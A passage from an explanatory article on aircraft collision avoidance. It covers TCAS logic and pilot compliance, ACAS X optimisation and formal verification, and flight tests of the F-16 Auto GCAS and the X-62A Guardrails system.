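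Version 7.1, whose standard dates from 2008, added logic that recognises such a "vertical chase". According to Kuchar and Drumm, the change EUROCONTROL proposed has the computer compare the aircraft's actual vertical motion with the order it gave, and use the actual motion if the two disagree. The proposal also removed the 100 ft condition.

The other main change was to the wording of an order. Version 7.0 could order a pilot to limit a climb or descent to 2,000, 1,000 or 500 ft per minute, or to zero, and the cockpit voice announced all of these as "adjust vertical speed, adjust". The correct response was always to reduce the vertical speed, but some pilots increased it and flew closer to the other aircraft. Version 7.1 replaces these orders with a single instruction to fly level, announced as "level off, level off". Levelling off is often a larger change in vertical speed than the encounter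 requires, so the FAA expected controllers to see more unexpected level-offs. The designers accepted this because pilots were less likely to misread the new order.

### Near the ground

Below 1,450 ft above the ground, TCAS withholds orders to increase a descent. Below 1,100 ft it also withholds orders to descend, and below about 1,000 ft it withholds all RAs. If an aircraft passes 1,100 ft while following an order to descend, the order changes to "do not climb". TAs continue, although the voice announcements stop at about 500 ft.

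According to Kuchar and Drumm, the 1,000 ft limit is meant to reduce nuisance alerts at heights where aircraft often fly close together, and to help keep TCAS orders from conflicting with terrain. TCAS has a radio altimeter that measures the height above the ground directly below but, unlike Auto GCAS, it has no terrain map. An aircraft descending at 2,500 ft per minute from 1,450 ft would reach the ground in 35 seconds, about as long as TCAS allows for an entire encounter at cruising height.

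Because of the inhibit, crews get no orders during the last part of an approach and the first part of a climb, where traffic converges on the runway. The January 2025 collision over the Potomac happened below 1,000 ft.

### How early the order comes

The order to the head-on jets comes long before their last safe moment. Safety analysts count an encounter as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft pass within 100 ft vertically and 500 ft horizontally. A pilot who responds in the way TCAS is designed for needs about 10.5 seconds to gain 100 ft, including the 5-second delay. The order comes 35 seconds before closest approach, so the pilot could wait about 24 more seconds and still gain 100 ft. The designers of Auto GCAS set the corresponding limit at 1.5 seconds.

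The pilot's reaction accounts for only 5 of the 35 seconds. Gaining 600 ft takes another 26 seconds because the manoeuvre is gentle enough for a pilot to fly by hand with passengers aboard. The FAA warns that pilots who overreact to an RA can injure passengers or damage the aircraft. An F-16 in a 5 g pull would gain 600 ft in about three seconds. Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, which Airbus offers as an option, could therefore save a few seconds but would not make TCAS a last-moment system.

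The large separation is also a buffer against uncertainty. The other aircraft's reported altitude may be wrong, its crew may change their vertical speed, and the pilot who receives the order may respond slowly.

### Orders during normal separation

Ordering a manoeuvre 35 seconds ahead means predicting what both crews will do in that time. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) points out that TCAS takes no account of controllers' clearances or pilots' intentions. Suppose an airliner is climbing at 3,000 ft per minute and its crew intends to level off 1,000 ft below another aircraft. When the two are 1,750 ft apart vertically, the time to equal altitude falls to 35 seconds. The airliner still has 750 ft to climb, and if the range test is also met, its crew may receive an RA 15 seconds before they would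 have levelled off anyway.

TCAS can delay an RA to the level aircraft by up to 5 seconds while it checks whether the other one levels off. Pilots can also prevent the problem by climbing more slowly. If the climbing aircraft in this example climbed at less than about 1,700 ft per minute, it would level off before the time fell to 35 seconds. This fits the official advice to keep to 1,500 ft per minute or less within 2,000 ft of the assigned altitude.

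*Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) provides the best evidence on how often TCAS gives orders in safe traffic. It analyses 36,689 RAs that US radars recorded around Boston, New York, Philadelphia, Dallas and Southern California in 2008 and 2009. It sorts the encounters by whether each aircraft was level or levelling off and by the vertical distance between the two at closest approach.

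About 66% of the RAs involved aircraft roughly 500 ft apart vertically, and another 7% involved aircraft levelling off 1,000 ft apart. Both are normal separations in American airspace. Controllers keep flights under instrument rules 1,000 ft apart vertically, but in good visibility they allow 500 ft between such a flight and one whose pilot is flying by sight. The altitude threshold for an RA is at least 600 ft, so two aircraft that pass correctly at 500 ft will trigger one if they come close enough horizontally. In about half of all the RAs, both aircraft were flying level roughly 500 ft apart.

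Most of these orders required little of the pilot. When both aircraft were level and 500 ft apart, 90% of the RAs only required monitoring the vertical speed, which meant continuing as before. Olszta and Olson conclude that TCAS was working as designed. The designers wanted an alert in this situation because a climb of 1,500 ft per minute would close the 500 ft gap in 20 seconds.

The count of safe encounters is probably somewhat too high. The sorting program had no record of the pilots' intentions and measured separation after any response to the RA, so some aircraft may have been 500 ft apart because a pilot followed it. The results also reflect American practice. Kuchar and Drumm found one RA for every 116 flight hours near Boston, about ten times the usual rate around European airports, and attribute the difference partly to American controllers' use of visual separation.

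Even so, 15% of the RAs at normal spacing, roughly 4,000 in this sample, were orders to climb or descend. Some were justified because one aircraft was manoeuvring toward the other. Others may have come from imprecise data. Most of the other aircraft reported their altitude in steps of 100 ft, which makes their vertical speed hard to estimate.

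## Simulation and proof: ACAS X and the effect of pilot response

Engineers judge collision avoidance systems by simulating dangerous encounters, because real collisions are too rare to rely on. Recorded alerts help only a little, since most come from aircraft that would have passed safely. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which has worked on collision avoidance for the FAA since the 1970s, built a statistical model of encounters in American airspace from nine months of radar recordings. The model contains the probabilities of different starting positions and speeds, and of changes in airspeed, vertical speed and rate of turn from one second to the next. A computer draws from these probabilities to generate millions of pairs of flight paths.

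The computer runs each encounter with and without the system and counts the near mid-air collisions. The risk ratio is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 0.05 means 5 near collisions occur with the system for every 100 without it, and a ratio above 1 means the system causes more near collisions than it prevents. Some of the near collisions that occur with the system would have happened anyway, and the system failed to resolve them. Others, which engineers call induced, happened only because the system intervened.

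The encounter model measures safety but not how much a system disturbs ordinary traffic. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes three further tests. Engineers replay more than 100,000 recorded encounters with the new system in place of TCAS. They simulate particular procedures, such as approaches to parallel runways, with and without pilot errors. They also alter old radar tracks to make encounters more extreme than any on record.

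### A table instead of rules

The hand-written rules of TCAS are hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the few changes in version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate. The FAA began research on a successor, ACAS X, in 2009. Its designers specify how aircraft and pilots might behave and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out the best advice for every situation.

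*Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) sets out the full method for an early research version of ACAS X. It describes an encounter by the relative altitude of the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, their horizontal distance and motion, the current order and whether the pilot is following it. It uses random accelerations to represent uncertainty about the future. The penalty is 1 for a near collision, 0.01 for a first alert, 0.01 for a reversal and 0.009 for a strengthened order, so a near collision is as bad as 100 first alerts. The system also receives a reward of one millionth for every second without an alert, which favors ending an order once the danger has passed.

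The computer starts at the moment of possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards one second at a time. This procedure is called dynamic programming. If J_k(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s with k seconds left, then

J_k(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · min J_{k−1}(s′, a′)

Here C is the immediate cost of the action, and T is the probability that the action leads to state s′ a second later. The minimum is over the actions a′ available in that state, so the calculation assumes that the system will choose the lowest-cost action from then on. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that the ACAS X table takes about ten minutes to compute on an ordinary computer and takes up about 300 MB.

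In flight, ACAS X allows for uncertainty about where the other aircraft is. Each second it turns the sensor readings into a set of possible states, weights them by likelihood, and selects the action with the lowest average penalty across those states. The research version also uses the aircraft's vertical speed to estimate the probability that the pilot is obeying. In one simulated encounter, this estimate reached 95% ten seconds after the pilot began to respond.

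### When waiting costs more than alerting

A small example shows how the timing of an alert follows from the costs. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer assume that a pilot who has received a first order has a one-in-six chance of responding in each second, which gives an average delay of five seconds. Suppose that n seconds remain in which a response would still come in time. The chance that the pilot misses all of them is (5/6)ⁿ. Suppose also that the chance of a near collision is 0.3 if nobody manoeuvres, and that there is a 0.1 chance that the next second's data will show the danger has passed. The expected costs are then

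alert now: 0.01 + 0.3 × (5/6)ⁿ

wait one second: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.3 × (5/6)ⁿ⁻¹

Waiting saves a tenth of the cost of an alert but gives the pilot one second less to respond.

| Seconds left for a useful response | Cost of alerting now | Cost of waiting one second | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0113 | 0.0105 | wait |
| 23 | 0.0145 | 0.0144 | wait |
| 22 | 0.0154 | 0.0155 | alert |
| 10 | 0.0585 | 0.0671 | alert |

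The alert comes with 22 seconds left, but it would come with 18 seconds left if the designers doubled the penalty for alerting. The probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 are invented and stay fixed in this example, whereas they are recalculated for every state in the real table.

In an encounter that Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer simulated, the expected cost was 0.044 for an order to descend, 0.046 for no order and 0.055 for an order to climb. The system ordered a descent, the option with the lowest expected cost, and the aircraft passed 441 ft apart vertically. When TCAS handled the same encounter, it gave the same order six seconds later, and a near collision followed.

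When two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, the optimised table may delay an order until it is clearer which of them will be higher, so it does not always act earlier than TCAS. Its timing also depends on how quickly pilots are assumed to respond. A simplified table computed for pilots who always take exactly five seconds gives no alerts in the last five seconds. If the model includes a chance of a faster response, the table also alerts within those five seconds. The designers of ACAS X therefore included a wide range of response delays.

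The table is optimal only for the penalties its designers chose, which they had to revise repeatedly. Holland and colleagues describe nine versions in fifteen months. The first three gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more orders to climb or descend, which disturb a flight most. The team raised the penalty for alerting and added one for orders that differ greatly from the aircraft's current vertical speed. The last version gave 28% fewer disruptive orders than TCAS and 50% fewer total alerts according to the paper's results section, although its abstract gives 59% for total alerts.

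### Risk ratios with an obedient pilot

Most published comparisons assume the standard pilot, who obeys every order with the delays and accelerations built into the TCAS calculations. On this assumption, Holland and colleagues simulated millions of encounters:

| | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Induced near collisions | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Unresolved near collisions | 1.90% | 0.67% |
| Total risk ratio | 3.60% | 1.48% |

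(The two TCAS parts add up to 3.52%, slightly less than the printed total.) ACAS X removed 59% of the risk that remained with TCAS and halved the near collisions that the system itself caused.

A year earlier, Kochenderfer and colleagues published risk ratios of 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X, a reduction of 46%. Their text gives the reduction as 47% in one place and 54% in another, but 54% is roughly the share of the risk that remains. ACAS X was still changing between the two papers. TCAS was already in service, yet its risk ratio fell from 9% to 3.6% in the later paper, presumably because the simulations differed. Risk ratios are therefore most useful for comparing two systems in the same simulation, and less reliable as a measure of safety in real airspace.

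### Slow and inconsistent pilots

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested what happens when pilots don't respond as the designers assumed. They simulated half a million encounters with pilots who always responded on time, and again with pilots whose delay was random. When an order changed, some of the pilots with random delays stopped manoeuvring until they responded to the new order, while others were likely to continue with the old one for a few seconds. The table gives near collisions per 100,000 encounters.

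| Simulated pilot | TCAS | Table optimised for a punctual pilot | Table optimised for a random delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on time | 11.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Random delay, stops when the order changes | 26.9 | 14.0 | 7.2 |
| Random delay, may continue with the old order | 20.6 | 9.3 | 6.5 |

For TCAS, replacing the punctual pilot with one who responds after a random delay and stops complying when the order changes raised the risk by 138%, although both take five seconds on average to respond to a first order. The risk rose just as much with the table built for a punctual pilot. The table built for a random delay performed almost as well as that one with punctual pilots and much better with the others. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and another aircraft without a collision avoidance system. The standard errors average about 10% of the estimates, too small to explain the large differences.

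These pilots all try to respond eventually. If a pilot ignores the order altogether and the other aircraft does nothing, the system has no effect and the risk ratio is 1. Suppose a fraction q of pilots respond in the standard way, with a risk ratio of R, and the rest do not respond. If their responses have nothing to do with how dangerous the encounter is, the overall risk ratio is

1 − q(1 − R)

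The figures from Holland and colleagues give risk ratios of 0.036 for TCAS and 0.015 for ACAS X if every pilot responds. If 86% respond, the ratios rise to 0.171 and 0.153, and ACAS X's advantage over TCAS shrinks from 59% to 11%. At that point, persuading more pilots to respond would prevent far more near collisions than improving the advice.

The assumption that response is unrelated to danger is probably too optimistic. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, a seminar paper from Lincoln Laboratory, used 80,955 radar recordings to estimate how likely a pilot is to obey in a particular encounter. Pilots were less likely to obey an order that reversed their present climb or descent, for example. Londner and Moss then simulated 3,976,080 encounters with TCAS version 7.1, weighting each by how often it would occur in American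 airspace. They did this once with TCAS on both aircraft and once with the other aircraft carrying only a transponder, and compared four assumptions about response:

| Assumption | First order is to climb or descend | Other first orders |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone obeys | 100% | 100% |
| One average for all encounters | 86% | 86% |
| Average by type of order | 66% | 100% |
| Estimate for each encounter | varies | 100% |

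The risk ratio rose with each row of the table, though the paper shows the values only as bars on a chart. The increase from the first row to the second is expected, because fewer pilots obey. The last two rows have the same average response, but the risk ratio still rose between them because pilots were least likely to obey in the encounters where obeying mattered most. In an extreme invented case, 90% of pilots obey in the harmless half of encounters and 42% obey in the dangerous half. The average response is 66%, but pilots don't respond in 58% of the dangerous encounters.

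Even the most detailed model assumes that pilots obey whenever the first order is not to climb or descend, so it leaves out some disobedience. Londner and Moss also warn that an inaccurate pilot model can lead designers to choose the wrong order. An order to descend might be safer for a perfect pilot, but an order to climb might prevent more collisions if pilots are more likely to follow it.

### Automatic response

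None of the four assumptions represents an autopilot that flies the order, but the first comes close, because an autopilot that always responded after 5 seconds at 0.25 g would produce the same result as the standard pilot. In the simple calculation above, replacing a group of pilots, 86% of whom respond, with such an autopilot would reduce the TCAS risk ratio from 0.171 to 0.036, a fall of 79%. Consistent timing is another benefit. In the comparison of punctual and random pilots, a reliable five-second delay with TCAS produced 58% fewer near collisions than a random delay with the same average, when the random pilots stopped manoeuvring after a changed order.

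At the usual climb rate of 25 ft per second, an autopilot that responded after one second instead of five would gain another 100 ft before closest approach, which equals the vertical limit for a near collision. These figures are estimates from simulated pilots, and they assume that the autopilot works and stays switched on. The autopilot would also reliably follow wrong orders. Holland and colleagues found that induced near collisions made up almost half of the risk remaining with TCAS, and an autopilot would not remove those unless its faster response happened to resolve them.

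### What the proof covers

Unlike a simulation, which can only sample the possible encounters, a proof can cover every encounter of a certain kind. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the ACAS X developers to attempt such a proof in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. Proving the table safe directly was impractical. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) estimate in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that it would involve at least half a trillion cases.

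Jeannin and colleagues instead worked out a safe region for each order, meaning the positions and speeds from which the order, if obeyed, prevents a near collision. Let r be the horizontal distance to the other aircraft, v the closing speed, and h the other aircraft's height relative to the pilot's own starting height. Let h_t be the least height the pilot's aircraft can have gained by time t. For a head-on encounter, an order to climb is safe if, at every time t,

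|r − vt| > 500 ft or h − h_t < −100 ft

For a climb order to be safe, the other aircraft must always be either more than 500 ft away horizontally or more than 100 ft below. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude and closing at 1,000 ft per second. A pilot who responds at once and accelerates at 0.25 g to a climb rate of 1,500 ft per minute gains 100 ft in about 5.5 seconds. The order is therefore safe if it is given when the aircraft are at least about 6,000 ft, or one nautical mile, apart.

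A second theorem allows for a delay in which the pilot may manoeuvre the wrong way. If the pilot in this example first accelerates downward at a third of g for three seconds, the aircraft needs about 17 seconds to get 100 ft above its starting height. The order is then safe only from about 17,500 ft away, nearly three times as far.

The proof, which a computer program called KeYmaera checked step by step, shows that no near collision can happen if every order lies within its safe region. It assumes that the sensors are perfect, both aircraft fly straight, the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed, and the pilot obeys within the allowed delay with at least the assumed acceleration. The theorem does not establish whether ACAS X gives only safe orders, so the researchers had to compare the table with the safe regions.

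The first check covered 4,461,600 head-on states in the July 2014 version of the table and assumed an immediate pilot response. The advice failed the safety test in 44,306 of them, or about 1.0% (the paper gives 1.2%). In 11,524 of these failures, the aircraft were already too close for any advice to help. In the other 32,782, different advice would have been safe.

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), by the same group, extends the check to all 648.6 billion grid points of the next version. With a three-second pilot delay, 2.3% of the points were counterexamples, where ACAS X gave unsafe advice although safe advice existed. With no delay, the figure was 2.4%. The remaining points include some where no advice could have guaranteed safety, so their shares, 97.7% and 97.6%, do not measure how much of the table is safe.

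In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft was climbing at 3,000 ft per minute toward another that was 1,200 ft higher and descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, they would have passed through each other's altitude well before they met and been about 1,000 ft apart at closest approach. ACAS X instructed the pilot not to climb. The aircraft levelled off, and the other descended to within 67 ft of its altitude as they met. The researchers attributed the problem largely to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing, which the developers began to correct.

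In another case, ACAS X gave no order when it should have. The other aircraft was 150 ft away horizontally, 1,000 ft higher and descending at 3,000 ft per minute. If the pilot had started climbing in the next second, an order to descend at the end of that second would have come too late.

A counterexample does not necessarily mean that ACAS X would cause a collision. The comparison assumes that the first order remains in force, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse it. It also leaves out the adjustments ACAS X makes in flight for coordination and for nearby ground. The check could also miss problems, because it covered only the grid points of the table. ACAS X interpolates between them and can issue an order that is not the best choice at any of the surrounding points.

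Later proofs relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) accounted for later orders. Cleaveland and colleagues let the other aircraft act independently, even in ways that interfere with the escape, and proved conditions under which a safe manoeuvre always exists.

The 2015 paper also suggests checking each order in flight and replacing any that falls outside its safe region. ACAS X would then be the primary controller in a run-time assurance system, with the proved regions as its monitor. The guarantee would still depend on the pilot obeying the orders and on the proof's other assumptions.

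### Encounters and crews outside the model

The model behind the table left out approaches to parallel runways because they carry little risk unless somebody makes a mistake. As a result, when Kochenderfer and colleagues replayed recorded approaches, ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of more than a third. The team found this fault because it had recordings of the procedure. Replaying recordings cannot show how the system would handle a procedure that does not exist yet or a combination of errors that has never occurred.

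More simulation does not solve this problem. *ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, reports billions of simulated flight hours. Those hours make the estimates more precise for encounters that the models can generate, but provide no evidence about other encounters. The stress tests extend the range of encounters, but somebody still has to decide how to extend it.

Crews are harder to model than aircraft. In Londner and Moss's simulation, a pilot either obeys in the standard way or does not respond. A real pilot can respond weakly, turn as well as climb, or follow a controller's instruction to do the opposite of the order, as one crew did at Überlingen. Londner and Moss's response data came from airspace around large airports and did not include controllers' instructions or the timing of traffic advisories. A fixed response rate also cannot show how a new system would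 change pilots' behaviour. Fewer needless orders might make pilots more willing to obey the remaining ones, but only experience in service can establish that.

### Approval and use

FlightGlobal reported in early 2026 that American and European regulators had acted to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace, but this does not oblige airlines to replace TCAS. A bill that would require the FAA to plan for widespread adoption had not yet become law. In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues expected the system to be operational around 2020.

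ACAS X is now a family of systems. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners, and ACAS Xo adds special treatment for procedures such as close parallel approaches. ACAS Xu and sXu serve large and small unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xr, for helicopters, was still a prototype in July 2025, according to the FAA. ACAS Xa can coordinate with aircraft that still carry TCAS, so airlines can introduce it gradually. It also still inhibits advisories at low height, so it would not have issued a resolution advisory before the Potomac collision.

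## Flight tests: finding a threshold that pilots accept

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. The software needed that rule expressed as a number, so the engineers had to measure how long alert pilots wait before they recover.

### Flying at the ground

In 1997, test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California repeatedly flew an F-16 at the ground and recovered at the latest point they found tolerable. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the method. The pilots dived in different conditions and rated how anxious they had felt when they started each recovery. The ratings showed the engineers whether a pilot had recovered sooner or later than intended. If a run felt comfortable, the pilot repeated it and recovered lower.

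The pilots triggered the Pilot Activated Recovery System (PARS) instead of flying these recoveries by hand. In a dive, PARS flies the same recovery as Auto GCAS, but it has no terrain map and acts only when the pilot triggers it. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) explains that its ordinary purpose is to let a disoriented pilot start an automatic recovery. In the trials, PARS flew the same manoeuvre every time, so the runs differed in when the pilot acted and not in how hard the pilot pulled.

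For each run, the engineers calculated how much longer the pilot could have waited and still cleared the ground. These trials produced the 1.5-second limit, which Lyons and colleagues call the "nuisance budget". In the 30° dive worked out earlier, with half a second of delay, an alert pilot would start to recover about 3.7 seconds before impact, at 460 m. The last safe moment to start is 2.2 seconds before impact, at 276 m. The automatic system has to trigger between these two points.

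Pilots typically pulled up about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which they could still avoid the ground. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an Aviation Week reporter's account of a 1998 demonstration flight, states instead that they pulled up about 1.5 seconds before they would hit the ground. In the 30° dive, pulling up that late would kill them, because the pull must start at least 1.7 seconds before impact.

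People also differ in how late they would pull up, which a single number doesn't show. On one run straight at a mountainside, the fly-up came at about the moment when the reporter, a former flight test engineer, wanted to shout "pull". The test pilot, Prosser, put his own limit up to two seconds later. That difference is larger than the whole nuisance budget, although only one of the two was a test pilot. The engineers had to correct for such differences when they processed the data.

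Lyons and colleagues argue that the timing rule is the same for all aircraft, because the recovery manoeuvre already reflects what each aircraft can do. But the pilots in these trials were flying a fighter, and the crew of a heavy transport might well want to act earlier. Testing this would require repeating the trials in a transport.

### Testing without hitting the ground

The engineers also had to show that the automatic system recovered in time, without risking the aircraft if it did not. One method was to let the pilot set a minimum height that Auto GCAS treated as the ground. In the 1998 tests, an American and Swedish team flew 29 flights and more than 350 test manoeuvres in an F-16 with this feature.

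On the reporter's flight, Prosser simulated a pilot blacking out in a turn. With the floor set at 6,000 ft, he entered a 5 g turn at 20,250 ft, relaxed his grip and let the nose fall. When Auto GCAS took over, the aircraft was flying at 530 knots with its nose 55° down, descending about 730 ft every second. Its lowest point during the recovery was 280 ft above the floor. At that rate of descent, the system could have waited roughly 0.4 seconds longer, so it acted well within the nuisance budget.

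The other method was to approach the limit in steps. *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009) sets out the plan for the 2009 and 2010 test programme. The team simulated every run first. The first flights left at least 4 seconds to spare, and later ones 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, but the sequence stopped earlier if the crew reached their comfort threshold. Engineers on the ground watched height, dive angle, bank, airspeed and system state. If any of these left its planned range, they called "abort", and the pilot squeezed the gun trigger to start PARS.

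For a simulated blackout in a steep dive, the pilot had to keep to tight tolerances, staying within 10° of the planned dive angle, 20° of the planned bank angle and 50 knots of the planned airspeed. The reporter's crew lost one run, a re-creation of a bombing accident, because the dive steepened to 28° instead of the planned 20°.

The plan covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, dives up to vertical, and upright and inverted flight with different loads. Over smooth terrain, it required at least 1.5 seconds to spare. Those runs went no further than the pilots' threshold, but in service the system triggers beyond it, with less time to spare. To study behaviour closer to the ground, the team had to rely on other test blocks, raised floors and simulation.

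### Nuisance results

In a nuisance test, the pilot flies aggressively near the ground and the system should do nothing. Skoog's plan gave these tests their own blocks, first with structured manoeuvres, then with unstructured flying, and finally as part of an operational assessment.

The 1998 account describes such flying in the most detail. With the floor at 50 ft, Prosser flew a tactical course about 200 ft above the desert at 520 to 560 knots. He crossed power lines and small ridges, and rolled inverted to pull down the far side of hills. A second run went down to between 100 and 150 ft. Neither run produced a nuisance fly-up. When he raised the floor to 200 ft and deliberately grazed it over a peak, the system gave a brief, mild nudge. This is good evidence that the design could work, but it comes from a demonstration flown for a journalist by a pilot who knew the system and the course.

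For the later programme, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, while Fabara reports more than 2,000. The larger figure may include recoveries that pilots started with PARS. According to Skoog, an earlier test aircraft made over 2,500 recoveries with more than 40 pilots, and in 1995 the system saved that aircraft from a real crash.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who valued the chevrons on the head-up display as well as the freedom from nuisances. In the 1998 version, the chevrons appeared five seconds before a fly-up, which gave pilots time to prevent it.

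The tests also changed how much control the pilot kept during a fly-up. At first a pilot could override it at any time by moving the stick. Skoog told the reporter that a 0.3-second override in the wrong direction had used up hundreds of feet of extra height. The team therefore blocked the pilot's roll and yaw inputs, but let the pilot pull harder. The pilot could still cancel the whole manoeuvre with a switch on the stick or a push of 19 lb.

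After 2010, engineers adjusted the predictions, recoveries, buffers and pilot interface. A squadron at Edwards had been flight-testing the production design since autumn 2011, and Jessica Peterson, who led its flight dynamics team, told Fabara that the changes were minor. Fabara gives no figures for how much the changes improved protection or reduced nuisances.

### Guardrails: a gradual alternative

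*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of software that takes control gradually, whereas Auto GCAS takes it almost all at once. The researchers and the Air Force Test Pilot School flew it at Edwards on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, between 9 and 20 September 2024, completing 14 test points in five flights. An AI can fly the aircraft, but a human flew all of these tests and deliberately tried to break the limits.

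Guardrails begins with the same question as Auto GCAS. The computer simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state, in this case a level turn through 180°, and finds the smallest safety margin along that path. Call this margin h. If h is zero, the aircraft is at its last safe moment. Auto GCAS compares its margin with a threshold, whereas Guardrails converts h into a blending parameter λ between 0 and 1:

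λ = e^(−β · max(0, h))

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The designers choose the constant β. Suppose that the pilot pushes the nose down toward a height limit and asks for 0.5 g, while the backup manoeuvre requires 1.5 g. These values are invented, but they show how the command changes as the margin shrinks:

| β × h | λ | Blended command |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.55 g |
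| 1 | 0.37 | 0.87 g |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.11 g |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.40 g |
| 0 | 1 | 1.50 g |

The backup has full control at the limit itself, and the mathematical proof that the aircraft stays safe depends on this. The proof is about a model of the aircraft and may not hold for the real aircraft. If β is very large, λ stays near zero until the margin is almost gone and then jumps to 1, so a last-moment switch is the extreme case of the same formula.

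The team set an altitude floor at 18,700 ft and a ceiling at 22,700 ft. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then to descend through the floor, but the aircraft crossed neither. λ stayed below 1 throughout, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot turned away from the ceiling, λ fell quickly to zero.

While the pilot kept pushing at a limit, however, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down. As it neared the limit, λ rose and the backup command moved it away. As the margin grew, λ fell and the pilot's push took effect again. Singletary and colleagues could have damped the motion with a stronger backup manoeuvre or a blend that gave the backup more control near the limit, but they chose to preserve the pilot's authority. They also found that the software became active relatively far above the floor.

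A geofence is an invisible boundary that the aircraft must not cross. The pilot flew straight at it, and Guardrails gradually banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the boundary. The pilot then commanded hard rolls toward the forbidden side for about 25 seconds, but λ was close to 1 and the aircraft held its course. In later tests the team combined the geofence with an altitude floor and limits on g. During one ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits, but the aircraft stayed inside the fence and above the floor.

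The aircraft exceeded only the limits on load factor. Guardrails never commanded more than 4 g or less than 0.2 g, but the measured value overshot by fractions of a g because the software modelled the response to a command as a simple lag, and the real controls are more complicated. Singletary and colleagues report 100% success on the test points, which is fair only if these overshoots don't count as failures. They did no harm at 4 g, a load that F-16 pilots routinely exceed, but an equally small error in height would matter much more near the ground.

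### A jolt or a gradual push

A pilot cannot miss an Auto GCAS fly-up. The 1998 aircraft rolled at 180° per second during the manoeuvre, and Skoog warned the reporter that pilots would bang their heads on the canopy. During one pilot-activated recovery, a data cartridge broke out of its case and flew around the cockpit. Singletary and colleagues instead wanted a change so smooth that the pilot would feel nothing abrupt. A smooth change is more comfortable, but a pilot who does not notice it may not realise that anything is wrong.

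Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in full control until the last second or so, then takes nearly all control for a few seconds. Guardrails takes a little control early and can hold an aircraft at a limit for as long as the pilot keeps pushing against it. Guardrails' approach suits a test range or a closed block of airspace, where a pilot may want to fly along the boundary.

An early, gentle recovery suits low-level attack flying much less. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) point out in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* that pilots may regard a gentle recovery as unnecessary because they could have flown a sharper one themselves. By the "timely and aggressive" standard, the X-62A's early activation above the altitude floor would count as a nuisance, but its pilots were not flying attack runs that it could interrupt.

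Acting late requires a more accurate model of the aircraft. The 1998 Auto GCAS software tracked fuel burn, the weight and drag of weapons, and its own processing delays. Guardrails treated the aircraft as a point with no wind and no angle between its nose and the airflow, and did not control airspeed. This simpler model was workable because Guardrails started early and its floor was thousands of feet up. The simplification still caused the aircraft to lose speed rapidly in some tests, and the team proposes further limits to prevent this.

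### Alert pilots and scripted dives

All of these pilots were awake, expected the intervention and knew how to stop it. Prosser imitated a blackout by relaxing his grip. A disoriented pilot may instead pull firmly in the wrong direction, and the 0.3-second override shows how much height the aircraft can lose as a result. The X-62A pilots fought the software, which is a harder test, but they knew where the limits were and were deliberately trying to break them.

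Test programmes are also too short to establish that nuisances are rare. Even if the 141 hours of F-16 testing had produced no nuisance fly-ups, the true rate could still be as high as three in 141 hours, or one every 47 hours, by a standard statistical rule. At that rate, 600 aircraft each flying 200 hours a year would have more than 2,500 nuisance fly-ups annually. The tests also involved deliberately diving at mountains, which is not typical flying, so the real rate could lie well outside this estimate.

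Flight tests also can't show how pilots change after relying on a system for years. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe Auto GCAS will always save them may fly more aggressively, and that they could use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they can go. The design assumes that pilots fly as they did before they had Auto GCAS, and a test pilot working from a run card has little opportunity to fly differently.

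## Radar records: how often pilots follow the orders

TCAS can only prevent a collision if at least one pilot follows its order. When TCAS issues an order, called a resolution advisory (RA), the aircraft's transponder sends the details to radar stations on the ground, so analysts can compare the order with what the aircraft did next. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, made this comparison for EUROCONTROL using twelve months of recordings from the busy airspace of western and central Europe. The recordings cover more than nine million flight hours and over a million cases of two aircraft coming near each other.

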